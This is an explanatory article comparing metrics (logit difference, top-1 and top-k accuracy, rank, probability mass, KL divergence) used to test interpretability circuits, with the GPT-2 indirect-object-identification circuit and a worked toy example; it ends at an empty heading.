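# Choosing Metrics for Mechanistic Interpretability Claims: Top-1, Top-k, Rank, Logit Difference and Probability Mass

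## How an extracted mechanism is tested against a model

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out how a neural network computes its outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, contrasts this with merely observing the outputs. A typical claim is that a few parts of a network do a certain job. To test the claim, researchers run those parts with the rest of the network switched off and compare the output with the intact network's. They need a metric to turn the two outputs into a number, and the same mechanism can score very well on one metric and poorly on another.

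### Tokens, logits and probabilities

A language model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 124 million parameters and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Interpretability researchers keep using it partly because it is tiny by current standards.

Inside such a model, as Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, lay out, each token starts as a vector, and every layer adds something to it. Attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another. MLPs, small feed-forward networks, transform the information at a single position. After the last layer the model multiplies the vector at the final position by an "unembedding" matrix, which yields one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores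 are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities: if z(i) is the logit of token i, then

p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j)), with the sum running over the whole vocabulary.

Adding 5 to every logit changes no probability, so a single logit means little by itself. The ratio between two probabilities depends only on the gap between their logits, since p(a)/p(b) = exp(z(a) − z(b)). A gap of 2 makes one token about 7.4 times as probable as the other, whatever the logits of the remaining 50,000 tokens. Each probability, however, depends on all the logits, so a token can be much more probable than another and still have a probability of 3% because most of the probability is on other tokens.

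### Indirect object identification and its circuit

The natural next word in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, made completing such sentences a standard task called indirect object identification (IOI). Mary is the indirect object and John, who appears twice, is the subject. They generated prompts from 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. They liked the task because a simple algorithm solves it: list the names so far, cross out any that occur twice, and output the one left.

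They then looked for the parts of GPT-2 small that carry out this algorithm. A model can be drawn as a graph, where the nodes are components such as attention heads and the edges are the flow of information between them. A circuit is a subgraph that researchers think produces a particular behaviour. The IOI circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, most of which belong to groups with recognisable functions. Duplicate Token Heads detect that "John" has occurred before. S-Inhibition Heads pass on that signal, which steers the Name Mover Heads away from "John", so they copy "Mary" into the output. Two other heads in the circuit, the Negative Name Movers, make the right answer less likely. Wang and colleagues still included them because the model uses them.

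The study examined only attention heads. All the MLPs stay active when the circuit runs, so the claim covers the heads but leaves out much of the rest of the network.

### Switching off everything else

Researchers can't run a circuit of 26 heads on its own, because later layers need input from earlier ones. Instead, they run the whole network and overwrite the signals that come from outside the circuit, which is called ablation. The three common types are zero ablation, which sets a signal to zero; mean ablation, which sets it to its average over a reference set of prompts; and resample ablation, which sets it to the value it took on another prompt.

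Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy, perhaps because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may rely on the average activation. They used mean ablation instead, averaging over prompts that keep the templates but contain three unrelated names ("ABC" prompts). This average preserves information that is constant across the prompts, such as the fact that a name belongs in this position. It removes details that vary, such as which name it is, and also the fact that one name is repeated, because no ABC prompt repeats a name.

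The choice of ablation thus changes what the circuit has to do. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, spell this out for IOI. Under mean ablation the circuit only has to pick the right name, given that a name is due. Under zero ablation it must also contain the machinery that decides a name is due. (The choice moves the scores as well, sometimes drastically.)

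Resample ablation is a form of activation patching, which copies a model's internal activations from a run on one prompt into a run on another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter saves the activations from the Louvre prompt, runs the Colosseum prompt with one layer's activations replaced by the saved ones, and measures how far the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". If it moves a lot, that layer carries information about which landmark the prompt names.

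Patching works in two directions. In noising, the researcher starts from the clean prompt, pastes in signals from a corrupted one and looks for what breaks the behaviour. In denoising, the researcher starts from the corrupted prompt, pastes in clean signals and looks for what restores it. Noising shows which signals are necessary and denoising shows which are sufficient, and neither implies the other. If a component C needs input from both A and B, corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back. If C needs just one of the two, restoring either brings the behaviour back, and corrupting only one doesn't break it.

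The second case occurred when Wang and colleagues knocked out all the Name Mover Heads at once. The gap between the logits of the two names shrank by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. Anyone relying on that experiment alone would have concluded that the Name Movers hardly matter. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns against the opposite error of reading a successful patch as proof that the patched components are *the* mechanism, when other pathways might have the same effect.

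A test of a whole circuit can run in either direction and can overwrite either the circuit or everything outside it. Miller and colleagues list the four resulting tests.

| Prompt the model runs on | Signals overwritten | Result if the circuit is right |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Circuit, with corrupted values | The behaviour breaks |
| Corrupted | Circuit, with clean values | The behaviour returns |
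| Clean | Everything else, with corrupted values | The behaviour persists |
| Corrupted | Everything else, with clean values | The behaviour stays absent |

The third row describes the usual test of faithfulness, meaning how closely the circuit reproduces the model's behaviour. Mean ablation uses averages instead of the corrupted values.

### The test, step by step

1. Assemble a set of prompts, each with a known right answer, and the reference prompts that the ablation needs.
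2. Run the intact model on each prompt and record the logits at the final position.
3. Run it again with everything outside the circuit ablated, and record those logits.
4. Turn the logits into a score for each prompt. The score might be the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", computed once for the model and once for the circuit. It might equally be a 1 if both runs have the same top token and a 0 if they do not.
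5. Average over the prompts.
6. Report one number, often the circuit's average as a fraction of the model's. For the IOI circuit the published figure is 87%.

After step 3, the researcher has two full lists of about 50,000 numbers for every prompt. In step 4, the researcher discards nearly all of this information. Most arguments about metrics are about what can safely be discarded at that point.

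Even deciding whether the model got a prompt right depends on step 4, because it requires a candidate set, the list of tokens among which to look for the top answer. Wang and colleagues compared only the two names, and GPT-2 small ranked the right one higher on 99.3% of prompts. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) let the model write freely and required its first word to be the right name. The model did so on 79.7% of 300 prompts, and failed on 42 of the 45 in which somebody hands over "the keys". The two studies used different prompts, so not all of the gap comes from the scoring. But a model that continues with "the" or "his" fails the open test and may well pass the two-name one.

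### The right answer or the model's answer

Because GPT-2 small makes mistakes, testing whether the circuit gets the task right is different from testing whether it does what the model does, mistakes included. Both tests require the same top answer on prompts that the model answers correctly, but different top answers on prompts that it gets wrong.

Researchers have often used "faithfulness" both for a circuit's contribution to good performance and for its coverage of everything that affects performance, for better or worse, as Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. They split the term into two scores, both based on the circuit's logit difference as a fraction of the model's, with a fully ablated network as the zero point, measured at many circuit sizes. The integrated circuit performance ratio is the area under the resulting curve,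 and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance is the area between the curve and 1, and zero is best. A circuit with a larger logit difference than the model's therefore improves the first score but worsens the second. This can easily happen because, as Heimersheim and Nanda note, leaving out components like the Negative Name Movers can make a circuit seem to recover the model's full performance or more.

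Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, examined errors individually, which neither score does. For each IOI prompt, they took the model's answer to be whichever of the two names it scored higher. They then split the prompts by whether that answer was right and measured how often a circuit gave the same answer in each group. Under mean ablation, the published circuit and three found by automated methods matched the model on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong.

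The published circuit reproduced 15.2% of GPT-2 small's errors. Since there were only two names to choose from, it must have answered the rest of those prompts correctly. That is better task performance than GPT-2 small's on these prompts, but it means the circuit fails to reproduce the model's behavior there. This failure is easy to overlook because fewer than 1% of all prompts were errors, so the circuit still agrees with the model almost 99% of the time overall.

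The published circuit matches the model's errors far less often than its correct answers, and near-ties, which any small disturbance would flip, explain little of that gap here. Zhang and colleagues compared the errors with correct answers that the model had given by an equally narrow margin, and the circuit still matched 94.9% of the correct answers and 14.8% of the errors. On some other tasks and models, the same check shrank the gap considerably.

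The right answer can still be a reasonable target, since someone who wants to know how a model solves a task may reasonably set its failures aside. Mueller and colleagues drop every prompt that the model answers wrongly in a separate part of their benchmark, which is about locating concepts inside a model. But if a circuit has passed only on prompts the model answers correctly, the result supports a claim about the model's successes and is weak evidence about its behaviour on the task as a whole.

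### Stringency

We can define a metric's stringency as the set of departures from the model's output that count as failures under it. This is more useful than ranking metrics on a single scale, as people often do when they call one stricter than another, because it allows two metrics to be strict about different things.

If the model puts Mary ahead of John by 0.1 logits and the circuit puts John ahead by 0.1, the logit difference has changed by only 0.2, but the top answer has changed. If the model puts Mary ahead by 4 logits and the circuit puts her ahead by 2, the logit difference has halved, but the top answer is the same. Each metric fails a circuit that the other passes, so neither is stricter overall. A metric is stricter overall only if it fails every circuit that the other fails and at least one more. For example, requiring identical probabilities for every token is stricter than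 requiring the same top token.

### One sentence, several claims

Zhang and colleagues examine an error GPT-2 small makes on the prompt "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to". The right answer is Sara, but the model scores Courtney higher. The published circuit scores Sara higher, so it doesn't reproduce the model's error, which raises the question of whether it explains the model's behaviour.

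This prompt counts in the circuit's favour if the behaviour is solving IOI, but the circuit has failed if the behaviour is what GPT-2 small does with this sentence. The behaviour could also be the strength of the model's preference, in which case the size of the margin between the names matters as well as its sign. Or it could be the entire prediction, including the probability of "the" or "him", which a comparison of two names doesn't measure. "Explains" could also mean that the model depends on these heads, and testing that requires ablating the circuit itself and leaving the rest of the model intact.

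The failure on this sentence seems to indicate that the circuit is missing something. Zhang and colleagues searched for heads to add back at particular positions, and the enlarged circuit reproduced 75.1% of the model's errors on fresh prompts, up from 14.2%. It lost only 0.41 percentage points of agreement on the prompts the model got right. Among other things, the added heads supply information about the object, which the three-step algorithm doesn't account for. Replacing that information with its equivalent for "snack" restored the right name on 107 of the 137 additional errors that the enlarged circuit had reproduced.

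The most ambitious claim about a circuit is that it is the computation the model really performs, and comparing outputs cannot establish this. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a simple copying task from five models, varying how common the words in the prompts were. Circuits from the same model often had different edges but were largely interchangeable. A near-perfect score for one circuit would therefore not have shown that its particular edges were the ones that mattered.

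## The same outputs scored by each metric: a worked example

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of five tokens, and we extract three circuits from it. The model and each circuit complete the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The table gives each token's logit, with its softmax probability in brackets. The numbers are invented and small enough to check with a calculator.

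| Token | Model | Circuit A | Circuit B | Circuit C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | 5 (0.826) | 3 (0.239) | 2 (0.369) | 8 (0.990) |
| John | 2 (0.041) | 0 (0.012) | 1.5 (0.224) | 2 (0.002) |
| the | 3 (0.112) | 4 (0.649) | 1 (0.136) | 3 (0.007) |
| a | 1 (0.015) | 2 (0.088) | 1 (0.136) | 1 (0.001) |
| him | 0 (0.006) | 0 (0.012) | 1 (0.136) | 0 (under 0.001) |

In circuit A, the logits for both names are 2 lower than in the model, and those for "the" and "a" are each 1 higher. In circuit B, the differences between logits are all small. Circuit C matches the model exactly except that Mary's logit is 3 higher.

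### The formulas

Let z(i) and p(i) be the model's logit and probability for token i, and let w(i) and q(i) be the circuit's. Token y is the correct answer, Mary, and token r is the alternative, John. Each formula below scores a single prompt, and a study averages these scores over its prompts.

The logit difference is z(y) − z(r) for the model and w(y) − w(r) for the circuit. Dividing one by the other gives the fraction recovered:

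fraction recovered = (w(y) − w(r)) / (z(y) − z(r))

Many researchers subtract a baseline from both values first. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) uses the logit difference on the corrupted prompt as the baseline, so a score of 0 means patching restored nothing and 1 means it restored everything. The worked example uses a baseline of zero. Any other baseline would change the scores of B and C but leave A at 100%, because A's logit difference equals the model's.

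The name "logit difference" covers several formulas. In a task about matching verbs to their subjects, *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) adds up the logits of all the singular verbs and subtracts those of all the plural ones. Zhang and colleagues use a margin, which compares the right answer with its strongest competitor in the candidate set:

margin = w(y) − max w(i), taken over the candidates i other than y

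If the two names are the only candidates, the margin is the ordinary logit difference. If all five tokens are candidates, it is 2 for the model, −1 for A, 0.5 for B and 5 for C. Circuit A's score falls from perfect to negative because its strongest competitor is "the".

The probability of the answer is q(y). The probability mass on a set S of tokens is the sum of q(i) over the tokens in S, and here S contains the two names.

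For the top-1 metrics, the circuit's answer is the token with the highest logit in the candidate set K:

top token = argmax w(i), with i in K

Top-1 accuracy scores the prompt 1 if this token is y and 0 otherwise. Top-1 agreement scores it 1 if the token is the model's own top token. The two metrics give the same score on this prompt because the model answers "Mary". Circuit A's result depends on whether K is the whole vocabulary or just the two names.

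The rank of the answer is 1 plus the number of tokens with a higher logit than y, and Hit@k is 1 if the rank is k or better. (Some code counts ranks from 0.)

Finally, the KL divergence of the circuit from the model is

KL = Σ p(i) ln(p(i) / q(i)), with the sum running over the whole vocabulary.

Each term is weighted by the model's probability, so errors on tokens the model gives high probability count most. For circuit A, the terms for Mary, John, "the", "a" and "him" are about 1.03, 0.05, −0.20, −0.03 and 0.00, which add up to 0.85 nats. The sum is never negative, although individual terms can be, and it is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

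| Metric | Model | Circuit A | Circuit B | Circuit C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference, Mary minus John | 3 | 3 | 0.5 | 6 |
| Fraction recovered | 100% | 100% | 17% | 200% |
| Probability of Mary | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Probability mass on the two names | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Top-1 over all tokens | Mary | the (fails) | Mary (passes) | Mary (passes) |
| Top-1 between the names | Mary | Mary (passes) | Mary (passes) | Mary (passes) |
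| Rank of Mary | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| KL from the model, in nats | 0 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.34 |

### Why the circuits come out in different orders

Circuit A matches the model's logit difference exactly, B is off by 2.5 logits and C is off by 3. The order reverses if we judge the circuits by KL divergence, with C closest to the model and A furthest.

Circuit A recovers 100% of the logit difference because both names lost the same 2 logits, which cancel in the subtraction. It has kept the preference for Mary over John but lost much of whatever made the model expect a name. In a real transformer this could happen if the circuit left out an attention head that boosts all names. Zhang and Nanda argue that such a head is important but shouldn't count as part of the IOI circuit, and they like the logit difference partly because it controls for heads of this kind. On that view nothing is wrong with circuit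 A, even though it would continue the sentence with "the".

Circuit C scores well on KL divergence even though Mary's logit is 3 too high, because Mary's probability was already 0.83 and the extra 3 logits raise it by only 0.16. An error of the same size in the other direction increases the KL divergence much more. If Mary's logit were 2 instead of 8, the KL divergence would be 0.94 nats and the top token would be "the". The two errors are equally large by logit difference, which is 3 in the model, 6 when Mary's logit is 8, and 0 when it is 2.

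Circuit C's 200% is a good score for task performance but a bad one for fit to the model. Real circuits can also exceed 100%. In Zhang and colleagues' IOI tests under mean ablation, a circuit found by ACDC, an automated search method, recovered 117% of the model's logit difference, and circuits found by another method, Edge Pruning, recovered 149%. Both methods search for circuits with a low KL divergence from the model, so neither explicitly rewards a larger preference for the right name. The result also depends on the type of ablation, since the same Edge Pruning circuits recovered almost exactly 100% under resample ablation.

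Circuit B has the opposite problem to A. Its preferences are in the right order but very weak, with only half a logit between Mary and John. Top-1 accuracy depends only on which token is highest, so B scores the same with a 37% probability on Mary as C does with 99%. All three circuits pass when top-1 compares only the two names, so that version of the metric can't separate them.

These metrics can disagree even more on GPT-2 small than on the invented model. Wang and colleagues measured a mean logit difference of 3.56 and a mean probability of 49% for the right name across 100,000 IOI prompts. A logit difference of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one, so on a typical prompt nearly all of the remaining 51% must be on other tokens, which the logit difference doesn't measure.

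### What a good score on one metric guarantees on another

Some of these results follow from others by definition. If the right answer is the top token in the whole vocabulary, it passes Hit@k for every k, and it is also the top token in any smaller candidate set that contains it. Neither implication holds in reverse. Circuit A passes Hit@2 and ranks the right name above the other one, but it fails top-1 over the whole vocabulary.

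If the KL divergence is zero, the two distributions are identical, so they match on every metric here. Heimersheim and Nanda expect the choice of metric to matter less when a researcher is confirming a finished circuit, since all metrics should agree by then. That is reasonable if the circuit's output is almost indistinguishable from the model's. If the outputs differ more, we need to know how small the KL divergence must be to guarantee anything about the top token.

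The answer depends on g, the gap between the model's two highest probabilities. If the KL divergence is below g²/2, the circuit must have the same top token as the model. The proof takes a few lines:

1. Suppose the circuit's top token is some token x other than Mary. Then q(x) is at least q(Mary), whereas in the model p(Mary) exceeds p(x) by at least g.
2. To close that gap, Mary's fall in probability and x's rise must add up to at least g. So at least one of the two probabilities has changed by g/2 or more.
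3. Pinsker's inequality, which the textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) states in the form needed here, holds that 2(p(E) − q(E))² ≤ KL for any event E. Let E be the event that the next token is the one whose probability changed by at least g/2.
4. Then KL is at least 2(g/2)², which is g²/2. A circuit whose KL divergence is below that can't have changed the top token.

Kasa, Dai and colleagues (2026) prove nearly the same result in *Fast-dLLM++*, to find out when a language model that fills in several blanks at once can choose each word separately and get the same answer as choosing the words jointly. They measure the gap in the approximating distribution, which here would be the circuit's, but the argument works with either distribution.

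For the invented prompt, g is 0.826 − 0.112, or about 0.71, so the limit is about 0.26 nats. None of the three circuits is below it. B and C still have the right top token, because being below the limit is sufficient for that but not necessary. The limit is also slightly lower than it needs to be, since the smallest change that removes Mary's lead is about 0.31 nats. That change gives "Mary" and "the" equal probabilities of about 0.47 and leaves the other tokens alone.

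Above 0.31 nats, the KL divergence no longer determines whether a circuit's top token is correct. Take a fourth circuit, D, with logits of 4.4 for Mary, 2 for John, 4.5 for "the", 1 for "a" and 0 for "him". Its KL divergence from the model is 0.34 nats, the same as C's to two decimal places and much lower than B's 0.52. Anyone choosing between B and D by KL divergence would therefore pick D, the circuit that gives the wrong answer, since its top token is "the".

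Real circuits also produce such reversals. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of same-sized circuits that automated methods had found for four language-model tasks. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the better KL score was worse at reproducing the model's answers on new prompts. For one task, which asks for a later year, they counted any valid year as correct, even if it differed from the model's answer. They note that a small change near a decision boundary can flip an answer, while a larger change elsewhere may not. The two scores came from separate sets of 100 prompts, so sampling noise probably accounts for some of the narrower reversals.

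The guarantee is also weaker in practice, because the limit can be much lower than 0.26 nats. On a prompt where the model gives its top token a probability of 49%, g can't exceed 0.49, so the limit is at most 0.12 nats. If the top two tokens' probabilities differ by only 0.1, the limit is 0.005 nats. The guarantee also applies to each prompt separately, so the average KL divergence over a dataset can be low even if the answer changes on some prompts, particularly those where the model was close to undecided.

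Pinsker's inequality gives a similar guarantee for probability mass. The circuit's mass on any set of tokens is within √(KL/2) of the model's, so at a KL divergence of 0.02 nats the two differ by at most 0.1. This bound applies to the probability of Mary, the mass on the two names, and any list of acceptable answers chosen later.

The top-1 result extends to the top k if g is the gap between the model's kth and (k+1)th probabilities. If the KL divergence is below g²/2, the circuit's top k tokens are the same set as the model's. *JuDi* (2026), a paper on comparing the predictions of two language models, derives an approximate bound of this kind from the models' logits. In the worked example, the model's top two tokens are Mary and "the". The gap between "the" and John, the third token, is 0.07, so the limit is only 0.0025 nats. Matching the whole top-2 list can therefore be much harder than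 matching the top token. Hit@2 is still easier to pass than top-1 accuracy, because it requires only that Mary be among the circuit's top two tokens.

The KL divergence and the top-two gap alone give no comparable guarantee for the logit difference. Suppose a circuit matches the model except that John's logit is −1 instead of 2. The logit difference doubles to 6, as in circuit C, so the circuit recovers 200% of it. But the KL divergence is only 0.08 nats, because the model gave John a probability of just 4%. Since 0.08 is well below 0.26, the circuit is certain to have the right top token. The less probable the alternative answer is, the more its logit can move without much effect on the KL divergence.

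The fraction of the logit difference recovered implies almost nothing about top-1 over the whole vocabulary, or vice versa. Circuit A recovers 100% but has the wrong top token, while Circuit B recovers 17% and has the right one. If Mary is the top token, its logit must be higher than John's, so the logit difference is positive, but it can be any size. And if the model's own top token is "the", a circuit can have the same top token and still give John a higher logit than Mary.

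So the metrics can't all be ranked by strictness, although top-1 over all tokens is stricter than both Hit@5 and top-1 between the names. A tighter pass mark doesn't change this, because a researcher who required a circuit to recover between 99% and 101% of the logit difference would still accept circuit A.

### A real prompt: the Eiffel Tower

The examples so far involve whole circuits, but the metric also affects which parts of a model a researcher thinks are responsible for its output. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a patching experiment on GPT-2 medium. They use the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of" and plot several metrics by layer for the same experiment.

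The rank of the right answer improves sharply around layer 15, where its logit overtakes those of the last competitors, and hardly changes otherwise. The probability rises sharply around layer 17 and levels off after layer 18. The logit difference changes smoothly and increases only modestly at layer 17. A researcher asking which layer matters most might therefore say 15 based on rank and 17 based on probability, while the logit difference suggests that several layers each contribute.

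The jump in rank appears only at the layer that pushes the answer's logit past its last competitor, though many layers may have helped to raise it. The jump in probability comes from the exponential in the softmax. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise a token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Two layers that add the same amount to the logit can therefore change the probability by very different amounts because one comes after the other.

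They recommend computing many metrics, since running the model takes most of the compute and scoring its output again takes almost none. They trust the logit difference most when the metrics disagree.

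## Logit difference

Researchers favour the logit difference mostly because it splits into one term per model component, which a probability or a rank does not. This works because every attention head and MLP in a transformer adds a vector to the residual stream, the running sum that carries information from layer to layer, and the model computes its logits from the final total. In 2026 Bayat Makou and colleagues still describe the logit difference as the generally recommended metric, for this reason and because it cancels whatever promotes both answers.

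### Why the contributions add up

Let x be the residual stream at the last position after the final layer. It is the sum of the token's starting vector e, the outputs a(i) of all the heads and the outputs m(l) of all the MLPs. The model divides x by its overall size ρ, a step called normalisation, and then takes the dot product with each token's unembedding vector to get that token's logit. Write w for the right answer's unembedding vector minus the alternative's. (Normalisation also rescales each coordinate by a learned constant, which we can fold into w.) Then

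logit difference = (w·e + Σ w·a(i) + Σ w·m(l)) / ρ

So, for a given ρ, each component adds a fixed amount to the logit difference, regardless of what the other components write. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a head that always lowers the logit of any repeated name by 1. This head adds 1 to the logit difference on every IOI prompt, but its effect on the probability of "Mary" depends on what the other components contribute.

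Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, checked this sum on Qwen3-4B-Base, which has 36 layers. Their prompts list example sentences, each followed by an arbitrary label such as "foo" for pleasant events and "bar" for unpleasant ones, and end with a new sentence for the model to label. The margin is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the other. For single-token labels this equals the logit difference, because the softmax denominator cancels. The sum of the components' terms matched the model's actual margin to within 0.045 nats on average. On prompts with twelve examples, the mean margin was 0.68 nats. Heads in the last six layers contributed 0.66, heads in the nine layers before those contributed 0.14, and the late MLPs subtracted 0.11.

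The logit difference also detects effects too small to change the answer. In the same model, Gao and Gao found that ablating any single head in the upper layers changed the margin by at most 0.14 nats. But ablating twenty of the heads that look up the matching label reduced the margin by 0.74 nats, while ablating twenty random heads had almost no effect. A metric that only detects changes in the answer would have shown no effect for most of these heads on most prompts.

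The sum is exact only for what each component writes directly into the output. It doesn't predict what will happen if we remove a component, because later components read the residual stream and may then write something else. In GPT-2 small, the backup heads that take over from the Name Movers badly distort such experiments. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) ablated each group and measured the drop in the logit difference. The drop was 0.74 for the backups and only 0.14 for the Name Movers, although the Name Movers are the heads that produce the logit difference in the intact model. When they also held sampled sets of later heads at their original values, so that those heads couldn't compensate, the drop was 1.16 for the Name Movers and 0.60 for the backups.

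### What cancels, and what that costs

Anything that shifts both answers' logits equally leaves the logit difference unchanged, which is why circuit A in the worked example scored 100% although it no longer predicted a name. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence that mentions the subject once more, such as "John had a good day", into the IOI prompts, GPT-2 small's mean logit difference hardly changed, from 3.55 to 3.64, but the mean probability of the right name rose from 49% to 59%. The wrong name has a probability of only about 3% on prompts like these, so most of the ten-point rise came from other tokens, meaning that the extra sentence made the model considerably more likely to produce a name.

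The problem is worse for multiple-choice questions. When Mueller and colleagues let GPT-2 small answer easy four-option science questions freely, it got 3% right. Picking a letter at random would give about 25%, so on most questions the model presumably doesn't answer with a letter. A logit difference between "A" and "C" would still give every prompt a score. Mueller and colleagues avoid this by checking free-generation accuracy first, and they use GPT-2 small only for the IOI part of their circuit benchmark. But that check covers only the intact model, so a circuit taken from a more capable model could still have a good logit difference after losing the tendency to answer with a letter.

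### Choosing the alternative answer

The logit difference compares the correct token with a second token, and the choice of that second token partly determines the task. In IOI the natural choice is the other name in the prompt. Patching experiments usually use the answer to the corrupted prompt, so a study that swaps the Eiffel Tower for the Colosseum scores "Paris" against "Rome". Mueller and colleagues follow this rule throughout their benchmark. They point out that if the corrupted IOI prompt contains a random new name, the metric measures how strongly the circuit favors Mary over a name that appears nowhere in the original sentence. A head that copies both Mary and John into the output would raise that score, even though it doesn't help distinguish between them.

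Zhang and colleagues use a stricter measure, the right answer's margin over the highest-scoring wrong answer in a list of candidates. Gao and Gao's margin involves only one wrong label. In Zhang and colleagues' task of completing Python documentation, the candidates are the right argument name and 13 distractors, and in their subtraction task they are the whole numbers from 0 to 99. The margin is the smallest logit difference between the right answer and any wrong candidate, so a positive margin shows that the right answer has a higher logit than every other candidate, not just one fixed alternative.

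The stricter margin loses some of the additivity because the strongest competitor can change between runs. In the worked example with all five tokens as candidates, the model's margin of 2 is over "the", but circuit B's margin of 0.5 is over "John". Dividing 0.5 by 2 gives 25%, but the two margins are measured against different competitors. We can still split either margin into contributions from components, but only after fixing the competitor.

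The logit difference between any fixed pair of tokens also includes the model's standing preference for one over the other. Gao and Gao separated this preference from the effect of the prompt's examples, using meaningful labels such as "animal" and "food". They ran each prompt once with the natural labels and once with the labels swapped. Half the sum of the two margins is the part due to the examples, and half the difference is the part due to the meaning of the words. The two parts were about equal in all three models they tested, at 2.2 to 2.9 nats each. A researcher who measured only the natural labels in Qwen would have found a margin of 5.4 nats and might have credited all of it to learning from the examples.

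Longer outputs have no single right token to compare. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu, 2026) studies how adding a vector to a model's activations changes whether it refuses a request, and it chooses a new pair of tokens at every position. It runs the altered and unaltered models on the same preceding text, takes the next token that each ranks highest, and measures the logit difference between those two tokens. This works for long responses, but the score covers only the positions where the two models' top tokens differ.

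### What the 87% claims

Wang and colleagues' figure of 87% for the IOI circuit is the ratio of two averages. The mean logit difference over their prompts is 3.56 for GPT-2 small and 0.46 lower, or 3.10, for the circuit. The typical odds favoring the right name over the wrong one therefore fall from about 35 to 1 in the model to about 22 to 1 in the circuit.

On sentences from the 15 templates, the circuit's mean gap between the two names' logits is 87% of the intact model's. To measure this, Wang and colleagues run all MLPs normally and hold every head outside the circuit at its average over the three-name prompts. They keep the circuit's heads active only at the token positions where they think those heads matter, which leaves 1.1% of all combinations of head and position. The 87% doesn't measure the share of prompts the circuit gets right, the share of the mechanism the researchers have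 found, or how often the circuit would continue the sentence with a name.

Other tests of the same circuit gave quite different figures. Zhang and colleagues, who subtract the score of a fully ablated network, measured 95.6% under mean ablation and 64.4% under resample ablation. Miller and colleagues ablated the connections outside the circuit, where Wang and colleagues had ablated whole heads. With connections restricted to the circuit's own token positions, the median score was well over 100%. They find this concerning, since they think that version best represents what Wang and colleagues actually proposed. They also found a wide spread between prompts, so an average near the model's can combine some prompts on which the circuit does far too well with others on which it does badly. (Wang and colleagues divide one average by another, and taking the percentage for each prompt first gives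 a higher figure.)

The best reason not to rely on the 87% is a comparison in Wang and colleagues' own study. They built a simpler circuit without the Negative Name Movers or the backup heads. Its mean logit difference was within 0.1 (about 3%) of the model's, so it beats the full circuit on this metric. But it did worse than the full circuit when they removed the same heads from the circuit and the model and checked whether the two still had similar logit differences. When they removed random sets of heads or a whole class at once, the simpler circuit's logit difference fell well below the model's because it lacked the model's backup heads.

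The full circuit passed those tests, but a search for the most damaging sets of heads found sets whose removal left the circuit and the model 3.09 logits apart. The simpler circuit did about as badly under that search. Wang and colleagues report these results themselves, and they base their case for the 26 heads on many experiments besides the one that produced the 87% figure.

### When damage raises the score

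The logit difference can rise because the right answer's logit rose or because the wrong answer's logit fell. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that this matters most in denoising, because the model probably favours the wrong answer on the corrupted prompt. Any patch that damages the model indiscriminately will then lower the wrong answer's logit and increase the logit difference.

Suppose the corrupted prompt swaps the roles of the two people, and the model gives John 49% and Mary 3%, close to GPT-2 small's averages on such prompts. The logit difference, Mary minus John, is about −2.8. On the clean prompt it would be about +2.8. Now suppose a patch damages the model so badly that every token gets the same logit. The logit difference becomes 0, halfway from the corrupted score to the clean one, so the usual formula gives 50% recovery even though the patched model can no longer predict text at all.

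In the usual circuit test, which runs on clean prompts, this kind of damage lowers the score wherever the model favors the right answer and raises it only on the model's errors. Using a different corrupted prompt also helps. If the prompt contains three unrelated names, little in it favors Mary or John over the other, so the corrupted score starts near zero and flattening the output barely raises it.

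The standard defence against false positives is to check each answer separately, on the assumption that this catches most of them. It catches the wrecked model, in which about 50,000 tokens are equally likely. Mary's probability falls from 3% to 0.002%, so the patch has made the supposedly recovered answer far less likely. Heimersheim and Nanda say the check is worth making but don't count how many false positives it catches, so "most" is a plausible guess.

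The check also depends on whether we look at logits or log-probabilities. Raw logits have an arbitrary baseline, so we should first subtract the mean over the vocabulary. Log-probabilities don't have that problem, but Mary's can rise even when her logit doesn't. If a patch pushes John's logit far down and changes nothing else, Mary's probability rises from 3% to about 6%, because the probability John loses is spread over the other tokens. This may be a real part of the mechanism, since removing the repeated name is a step in the IOI algorithm, but it isn't evidence that the patched component promotes Mary. Looking at both quantities lets us distinguish promoting Mary from suppressing John.

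Neither quantity helps identify a circuit that scores well because it leaves out the parts of the model that oppose the right answer, since leaving them out actually raises that answer's logit.

### Components that hurt, and scores above 100%

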